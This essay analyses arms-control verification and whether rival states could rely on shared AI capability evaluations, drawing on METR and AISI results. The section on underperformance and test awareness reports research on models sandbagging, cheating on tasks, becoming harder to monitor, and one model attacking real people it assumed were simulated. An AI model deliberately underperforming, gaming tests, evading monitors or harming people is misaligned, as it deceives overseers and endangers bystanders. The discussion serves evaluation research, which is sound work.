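In the model, A could build a new weapon, and B wants to prevent this. B can attack, build more weapons of its own, or offer A better terms in their dispute as long as A stays unarmed. If A accepts but arms in secret, B has some chance of noticing, and that chance is higher if A has allowed monitoring.

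A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that B must be likely enough to catch A cheating that A would rather comply. The security requirement is that B must not learn so much from monitoring that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between the two the *transparency–security trade-off*.

A simplified, one-round version shows how they interact. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. A can secretly build a weapon, at a further cost of 0.05, that raises its chance to 0.8. If B catches A, they fight before the weapon is ready. As before, D is how much A's present chance of winning falls because of what B learns.

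Cheating is worth 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.65 to A if it succeeds, and 0.5 − D − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35 − D if B catches it. If B catches cheats with probability t, A can therefore expect

0.65 − t(0.3 + D)

from cheating, and the deal has to give it at least as much. A will also never take less than 0.4, which it could get by refusing all monitoring and fighting. B could get 0.4 + D by attacking, so it will leave A at most 0.6 − D. With some invented values for t and D, the results are:

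| Monitoring | Chance of catching A (t) | D | Least A will accept | Most B will leave A | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellites | 10% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 | No |
| Good satellites | 30% | 0 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Inspections anywhere | 90% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | No |

In what Coe and Vaynman call a *closed deal*, B uses its own satellites and spies to check that A is complying. In an *open deal*, A cooperates by admitting inspectors or handing over information. In this example, B would almost certainly catch A cheating under the most thorough inspections, but A won't let the inspectors in because B can't credibly promise to ignore what they see.

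In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring never weakened A, even if A's new weapon would be decisive and B would be slow to respond. Under perfect monitoring, B would know about any cheating as soon as it began, so B would be no worse prepared than if there had been no deal. Both sides would also have saved the cost of the race up to that point.

The proof assumes that A can make only modest progress before B can next react. If A could finish the weapon between checks, it might gain by cheating even under perfect monitoring. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, but may be less so for AI if a system's abilities can improve suddenly.

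How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors have to visit and what else is there. To check a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, they need access to a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs is much harder to check, because the work is quick, takes little space and could happen at any of a country's military bases. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspections there could have helped the United States choose targets.

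### Iraq and the powers between the wars

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted to be sure that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Both countries would have been much better off if inspectors had established this.

American intelligence couldn't establish on its own whether Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Iraq had come very close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War and still had people who knew how to build one. It had also hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002, American agencies had little direct evidence that the programmes were continuing, but this didn't reassure them because they knew how good Iraq was at concealment.

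Inspectors could have settled the matter, but Saddam had good reason to fear them. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal safety. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger the inspections posed to the regime.

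Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, as the customer in Milgrom's furnace example would have. A government that refused to let a rival test its AI systems could expect similar suspicion, whatever its reason for refusing.

Coe and Vaynman rely on work by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the usual explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Their claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off is more doubtful. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely. A government that was already trying to overthrow Saddam might have kept trying even after it got its proof.

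The great powers limited their navies without inspectors in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. The treaties capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The French thought it difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it." The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

The same powers failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so spies could not easily tell who was complying. Inspections might have worked, since the Allies had already used them to supervise German disarmament. But the United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines, and Britain had let some of its stocks of war material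 run down "to a dangerously low level." France was counting on a British promise to help defend it against Germany, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep it.

Inspections could have weakened Saddam, but inspections of Britain would mainly have shown that it was already weak. Like the weak A in the offer model, Britain therefore had reason to refuse even a test that leaked nothing an enemy could use.

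### The Cold War missile talks

American officials understood the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US."

In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on American and Soviet missiles and bombers at their current levels, with extensive inspections in both countries. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials had privately decided that they didn't want inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn too much about American warheads. But they also thought they couldn't check Soviet compliance without inspections, so the two countries never agreed to the freeze.

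The two countries reached a similar agreement without inspections in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). By then, the United States had much better satellites. These could reliably photograph launchers but not missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites had made a deal possible without inspections.

Vaynman later offered another explanation in *Dual Use Deception*, written with Tristan Volpe. The paper points out that American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites. American analysts could now easily tell them apart, and Vaynman and Volpe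 argue that this had little to do with better satellites.

A third possible explanation is that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the SALT negotiations came after the Soviet Union reached rough parity. Since all three changes happened before SALT I succeeded, comparing it with the Freeze can't show how much each change mattered.

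The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a better test, because both rounds dealt with the same weapons. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites weren't enough to monitor them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials also began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended against any inspections.

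One difficulty was that a Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The first stages of the two missiles were identical. Opening every container would have let inspectors tell the missiles apart, but it would also have shown them far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed placing a type of X-ray sensor at the factory exit that could measure a missile's second stage without anyone opening the container. The Soviet Union might still have been able to hide some violations, but the Americans considered the arrangement good enough. The arrangement became part of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, an open deal that eliminated these missiles.

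Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspecting conventional forces in August 1986, General Akhromeev objected that the inspectors would find weak and disorganised divisions and "see all that shame." The politicians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgement about the trade-off, in which the leadership decided that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening it much. But better sensors don't explain all of the change, because Mikhail Gorbachev was also a new leader overruling his generals, and he stood to gain more control over them through inspections.

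Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the periods they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This is the total cost of those races, and nobody knows how much of it better verification would have saved. They chose their cases for variety rather than at random, so the cases are good evidence that the trade-off has mattered in very different settings, but much weaker evidence of how often it was the main obstacle.

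### New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each side had to declare how many warheads were on each missile. Inspectors could then visit a base and check the declarations.

Under New START, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that both used all 18 in 2011 and that by 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces. The negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said that both countries had grown used to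 having their deployments "laid bare to the other side."

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia did not let them resume. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that President Putin wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data but said it would keep to the limits on weapons. In June, the State Department (2023) announced that the United States was also withholding notifications and refusing inspections, though it would still tell Russia about missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

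American estimates then became less certain. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the department's assessment that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. But the department saw no large-scale activity above the limits, and CBS News reports that the department's assessment in January 2026 was similar. So without inspectors, American intelligence could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one.

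In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not take up the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. On 11 February, Russian officials said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that on 17 February a senior American official denied that the two countries had informally agreed to do so.

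On 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks." The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not limit weapons or provide for verification. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable. The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for early disarmament talks, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the United States was still not negotiating with either country in December.

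The transparency–security trade-off doesn't easily explain why New START collapsed. Both sides had accepted the treaty's inspections for about a decade, and the procedures hadn't become more intrusive. American inspectors probably became a greater security risk to Russia once the United States was arming Ukraine. But Russia's stated demands were mostly about the war, and no change to the inspections would have met them.

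### Could politics explain the record instead?

Many earlier writers on arms control thought domestic politics was the most serious obstacle. American administrations often had to satisfy senators who were sure that the Soviet Union would cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that this obstacle also comes from the trade-off. If inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, a government could satisfy its most suspicious critics by accepting whatever monitoring they demanded.

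This is a good reply to people who oppose a treaty because they fear cheating, but some opponents want more weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that as New START was ending, some members of Congress stressed the need to modernise American nuclear forces. It also cites a Pentagon estimate that China, which was never part of the treaty, may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Even perfect inspections in Russia would not limit China's arsenal. Coe and Vaynman argue that even people who want superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal, but a rival may not agree to stay weaker.

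Governments also don't always mean what they propose. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes asked for inspections it would have refused on its own territory, expecting the Soviet Union to reject them and take the blame. When such talks failed, the trade-off may have been only an excuse.

Another theory is that states try to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the records of the interwar conferences. Delegates discussed the distinction, but each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

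The severity of the trade-off has to be judged separately from whether talks succeeded, or the theory becomes true by definition. The best evidence of severity is what officials wrote privately before they knew the outcome. The British Admiralty was worrying about its empty stores in 1932, while disarmament talks were still going on, and American officials in 1964 objected to inspections that their own negotiators were demanding. Such records make the trade-off hard to dismiss, even if politics decided some of the cases.

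### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. One is *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely.

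*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. The less integrated a technology is, the safer it is to open to inspection. Nuclear technology is important but has few uses, mostly in isolated facilities, so an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks. Drones have many uses, and someone who inspects one kind may discover weaknesses in others.

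Vaynman and Volpe apply these variables to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons. Some of the technologies change category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements with few verification problems | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
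| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements that often need intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

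Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle would not be used for sabotage. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose enough sensitive information to "create an unacceptable risk."

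Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from the outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. Because armed forces and companies will use AI for so many purposes, that access could also expose a lot of other information. This is a prediction, since AI is not among the 24 technologies they studied, and they left out technologies that only improve other weapons.

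They also predict what would happen if states tried to limit military AI, which is different from measuring what it can do. Inspectors enforcing a ban would have to work out whether a system was for military use, but testers could measure its hacking ability without knowing this, because the ability is relevant to a conflict whatever the system's official purpose. A shared evaluation therefore avoids much of the difficulty of telling military systems from civilian ones, but it could still expose other secrets.

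Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to restrict how they use AI than to limit the technology itself. A rival can often see the effects of an action, but only after any damage is done. On 11 November 2026, The Moscow Times relayed a report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing limits on the use of AI in their nuclear arsenals (*Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026), but the declaration they issued in Shenzhen eight days later doesn't mention AI.

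### Counting weapons and measuring strength

New START inspectors could check whether a Russian missile carried the declared number of warheads without learning how accurate the missile was or how well the warheads worked. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory only had to distinguish one type of missile from another. In both cases, negotiators could keep a great deal hidden because compliance depended on a few simple facts.

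A shared evaluation has to cover more than facts like these. The testers can hide a system's methods, but they have to reveal how well it would perform in a conflict, because B's offer depends on that.

A numerical limit also lets rivals avoid arguing about who is stronger. The United States and Russia could both accept 1,550 warheads without agreeing on whose were better. It is much less clear what rivals would count for AI. A state can run as many copies of a system as its computers can support, and one very capable system may matter more than a thousand weaker ones.

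In one respect, though, a shared evaluation requires less than arms control. Iraq had to prove that it had no banned weapons anywhere in the country, and it couldn't do that without opening the palaces. If A is strong, it only has to demonstrate an ability it has, and it can hold the test where there is nothing else to see. But if B also wants to be sure that A isn't keeping a better system in reserve, A, like Iraq, has to prove that something doesn't exist.

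## Can AI evaluations measure what decides a conflict?

Inspectors can check a treaty by counting missiles, but B's offer depends on p, which no AI test measures directly. To estimate p from a test score, B has to judge whether the system would do as well outside the test, what its success would achieve, and how much that would affect the outcome of a war.

Suppose A plans a single cyber operation, which works with probability m. A's chance of winning the war is p0 if the operation fails and p0 + g if it works. Then

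p = p0 + m × g.

A hacking test provides evidence about m, and how much that evidence matters to B depends on g. If p0 is 0.5 and g is 0.1, learning that m is 0.9 rather than 0.3 raises B's estimate of p from 0.53 to 0.59. If g is 0.4, the same discovery raises it from 0.62 to 0.86.

### From a simulated network to a war

In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. Its reliability is still in some doubt, because a system that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of 12 straight successes. At that rate, if A's plan depended on breaking into five such networks in a row, it would work only 29 per cent of the time.

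More runs would reduce this doubt, but they wouldn't show how the system would do against a network with people defending it. AISI could add human defenders who don't know when the attack is coming. It could also ask expert human hackers to attack the same network, as a baseline for the AI's score. The AI mainly saves A some staff if the experts usually succeed, but it may give A an ability that A couldn't have hired if they usually fail. Most military AI will have people working with it, so a randomised trial in which only some human teams get the AI's help would come closer to measuring what a military wants to know.

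AISI also tests skills other than hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas that include chemistry and biology. Tests in these two areas probably resemble real attacks less closely than hacking tests do, because an AI system can carry out most of a cyberattack on its own, but someone still has to do laboratory work to turn knowledge of chemistry into a weapon.

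Even a successful break-in may achieve little. A might steal B's supply plans, but B could then change them, or A's commanders could receive them too late. Military exercises could test whether real units can use such information in time. War games could estimate g by playing the same campaign with and without the cyber operation. But the game's designers must decide what a successful cyberattack does, so the result may only reflect their guess.

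Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of victory. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training, and a war would probably produce many such situations.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, runs one of the most closely watched evaluation programmes. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they cover some of the skills a state would need to carry out a cyber operation or build better AI.

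*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*. This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human would take, not the time the system itself works, which is usually much less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI system's time horizon. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. The AI system then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

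In a simple version of that curve, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the length of the task. A system with a 27-hour horizon would then complete a task of nearly 7 hours 80 per cent of the time. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. A commander who gets one attempt may care most about the 99 per cent horizon, which METR doesn't report because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

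A 50 per cent success rate can also mean either that a system fails half the time on every task or that it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, A could try four times and succeed at least once in 94 per cent of cases. But trying again doesn't help with tasks the system always fails at, and a rival who knew which tasks these were could plan around them.

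The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks by November 2026. This figure applies to tasks with answers METR can check. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Clean tests and messy work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are unusual in having clear instructions and clear criteria for success. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. The people whose times set the human baseline were new to each task, so they probably took longer than experts familiar with the project would have.

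Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between test results and real work using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. Naam estimates that at 80 per cent reliability, time horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times those in Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam gives a horizon of 26.7 hours based on the tests, but about 12 minutes based on OpenAI's data.

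These ratios are rough. Naam got the test-based horizons by converting scores from another index, so they include any error in the conversion. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. But even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, a rival that assumed a 27-hour horizon applied to ordinary work would badly overrate the system.

The gap may be especially large for military decisions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train systems on the results. A general, by contrast, may not find out for months whether a plan was good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems had to design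 new evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like commanding an army, but all three depend on judgement.

### Why the score is usually a lower limit

Although a test can exaggerate how well a system would do in real work, it usually understates what the system can do on the tested tasks. A system that succeeds without cheating has the ability, but a failure might mean that it lacks the ability, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that it ran out of time.

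METR tries to reduce this problem through elicitation. It first runs each system on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that connects the system to its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the full test and checks afterwards whether the system had a large enough budget. But no tester can try every approach. Claude found its attack on a weakened encryption standard only after a researcher persuaded it to keep trying, and a less patient tester might have recorded a failure.

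A system can also improve after the test without new training. Its owner might give it better tools, more computing power or a team of other AI systems to work with. B would then face a stronger system than the one it saw, even if A had been honest. Testers can allow for some of this by running the system with different amounts of computing power and reporting how fast its score rises. If the score is still rising at the largest amount tested, B should expect it to rise further with more.

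Cheating can instead make a score too high. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a system may have exploited a flaw in the task, and several people then review them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by GPT-5. If reviewers miss such a case, the score is a lower limit only on the system's skill at finding flaws in tests.

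B therefore can't correct a score just by adding a margin. A's system may be better at hacking than the test suggests, but worse at the other things that make hacking useful in a war.

### Underperformance and test awareness

Testers usually assume that a system is performing as well as it can. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported in January that AISI had found models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. So a government that wanted to hide its strength might be able to get a system to underperform, and testers can't assume that a poor score shows what the system can do.

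Testers can check an AI system's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. When METR tested GPT-5, it used another AI to review that reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how the company had trained and handled the model. A rival state would have much less reason than METR to believe such answers.

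The method may also be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let people or other AI systems catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a system behaves as its developers intend. Test awareness is a serious problem there, since a system that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently at other times.

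In a capability test, the testers often tell the system exactly what they want. AISI told the models in the Zero Energy test to take control of the research systems, and guessing that it was a test gave a model no obvious reason to try less hard. The 96 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low. A model that considers whether it is being tested has also not necessarily concluded that it is.

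The figure doesn't show whether the model can tell tests from real work, either, because that depends on how often the same thought appears in its reasoning when nobody is testing it. A thought that also appears in 90 per cent of real jobs is almost useless as a guide. If it appears in only 5 per cent, it is nearly 20 times as common in tests, and a system disposed to hide an ability could often detect when to do so.

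Anthropic's own figures connect evaluation awareness to behaviour only loosely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which 43 per cent of the transcripts showed awareness that shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

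A model that suspects it is being tested might even get a higher hacking score. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with AISI's test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and attacked them. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Believing that nobody would get hurt clearly didn't make the model hold back, but it is less clear whether that belief made it try harder. Testers could find out by giving a system the same task with and without signs that it is a test.

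### How quickly a result goes out of date

At METR's November rate, the time horizon of the best public models doubles every 3.6 months. Evaluation results would stay current for longer at the older rate, a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

| Age of the result | Growth since then, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth since then, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
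| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |

A six-month-old result therefore understates the current horizon about threefold. A's chance of winning, p, depends mostly on the gap between the two sides, so it may not have changed if B's systems improved just as fast. But old results can badly distort estimates of that gap. Suppose the latest tests give A and B each a 27-hour horizon, but B's test is six months older. If B has kept up with the trend, its newest system has a horizon of about 86 hours. Rivals who wanted a fair comparison would have to test on roughly the same date and repeat the tests often.

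Measuring what decides a conflict would be difficult with METR's current methods. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR can't cover every new model and publishes time horizons only for public ones. A government that used these results to judge a rival would see only systems the rival had already released, while the rival's laboratories might have stronger ones.

Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate how quickly it is improving. In mid-January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released less than three months after the previous leader, Cotra called the January forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

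That estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do almost everything in the test. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and METR's experience over the year shows several reasons why. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It needed longer tasks, but these take a lot of expert time to calibrate. Having two experts each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

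The choice of tasks also affects the trend, and long, open-ended tasks are the hardest to score. If METR uses only tasks that a program can check, it measures a shrinking share of what matters, but if it adds tasks that need human judges, the judges may disagree.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value behind a 27-hour estimate could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. If both rivals used the same tasks, they would have the same error, so it would distort a comparison between them less than an estimate of what either could do.

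### Would two rivals read the same score alike?

Two rivals can accept the same measurement of AI capability and still misjudge the size of a lead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rival that looked only at the multiples would treat them as equal progress.

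Different measures of AI progress can also show different trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes data from OpenAI on 13 models' *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in this case computer code. By METR's estimate, loss has fallen between four and ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Yet two indices that combine the results of many capability tests show no such acceleration. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of output, which would affect the indices but not the loss. Until researchers explain the discrepancy, two governments using different measures could disagree about whether AI progress has suddenly sped up or remained steady.

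More access doesn't always resolve such disagreements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up its own research. Much of that evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it, even though they weren't preparing for war and had little reason to deceive each other. Outsiders had less evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative.

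Public reactions differed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the report's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up (range about 1.3 to 3) as a sign that AI might be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement. Twelve days later, Naam used the workplace data to argue that such forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Because they drew on different evidence, a shared evaluation might have narrowed their disagreement, but each would still have had to decide which evidence mattered more.

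Rivals could face the same difficulty with g, the amount by which a successful operation raises A's chance of winning. Suppose both sides agree that p0 is 0.5, but A thinks g is 0.4 and B thinks it is 0.05. Without a test, both put m at 0.3. A then puts its chance of winning at 0.62 and B puts its own at 0.485, for a total of 1.105. If war costs each side 0.1, they can still find a deal, because the total is below 1.2.

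Now a test convinces both sides that m is 0.9. A's estimate rises to 0.86 and B's falls only to 0.455, for a total of 1.315. No deal can satisfy both sides now, even though they agree on m. In general, their estimates add up to 1 + m(gA − gB), where gA and gB are the two sides' views of g. If A expects more from the operation than B does, every increase in m widens their disagreement about the war.

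Two perfectly rational sides would treat this disagreement as a reason to reconsider, but governments may instead conclude that the other side doesn't understand modern war. Goldstein suggests that if the rivals are an AI system and a human government, they may also analyse the same data very differently.

The rivals could try to agree on g before the test, for instance by playing a war game and accepting its result in advance. But to make the game realistic, A would have to show how it planned to use the operation, and B would have to show how it would respond, which would help each side counter the other. Japan could not explain its plans to Russia in 1904 for the same reason.

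## How could a rival check a result without learning too much?

Even if two rivals agreed on what a test result meant for p, B would still have to decide whether to believe the result. To rely on a test of A's AI, B needs to know four things:

- The model in the test was the one A named.
- The test followed the rules the two sides had agreed on.
- The testers made a real effort to bring out the model's full ability.
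- A has no stronger model in reserve.

A could cheat to look stronger, for example by having human hackers secretly help the model, or to look weaker, by substituting an older model or withholding the tools the model works best with. B could rule out much of this by testing a copy of the model on its own computers, but then B would have the model too. The methods below try to give B an answer without giving it the model, and none covers everything.

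| Method | Right model? | Agreed test? | Full effort? | No stronger model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Yes, with enough access | Yes | Partly | Only where it can look |
| Joint testing by government institutes | Partly | Yes | Yes, if B's experts take part | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, unless A tampers with it | Yes, unless A tampers with it | No | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
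| Monitoring of computing power | No | No | No | Partly |

### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector can recognise a warhead by its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the detailed measurement and displays only a simple answer, such as a green or red light. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. It measured a real plutonium component from a nuclear weapon and showed the Russians only whether the component met agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.

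Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light to turn green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an object is identical to a reference warhead, which the inspector might pick at random from the host's deployed missiles.

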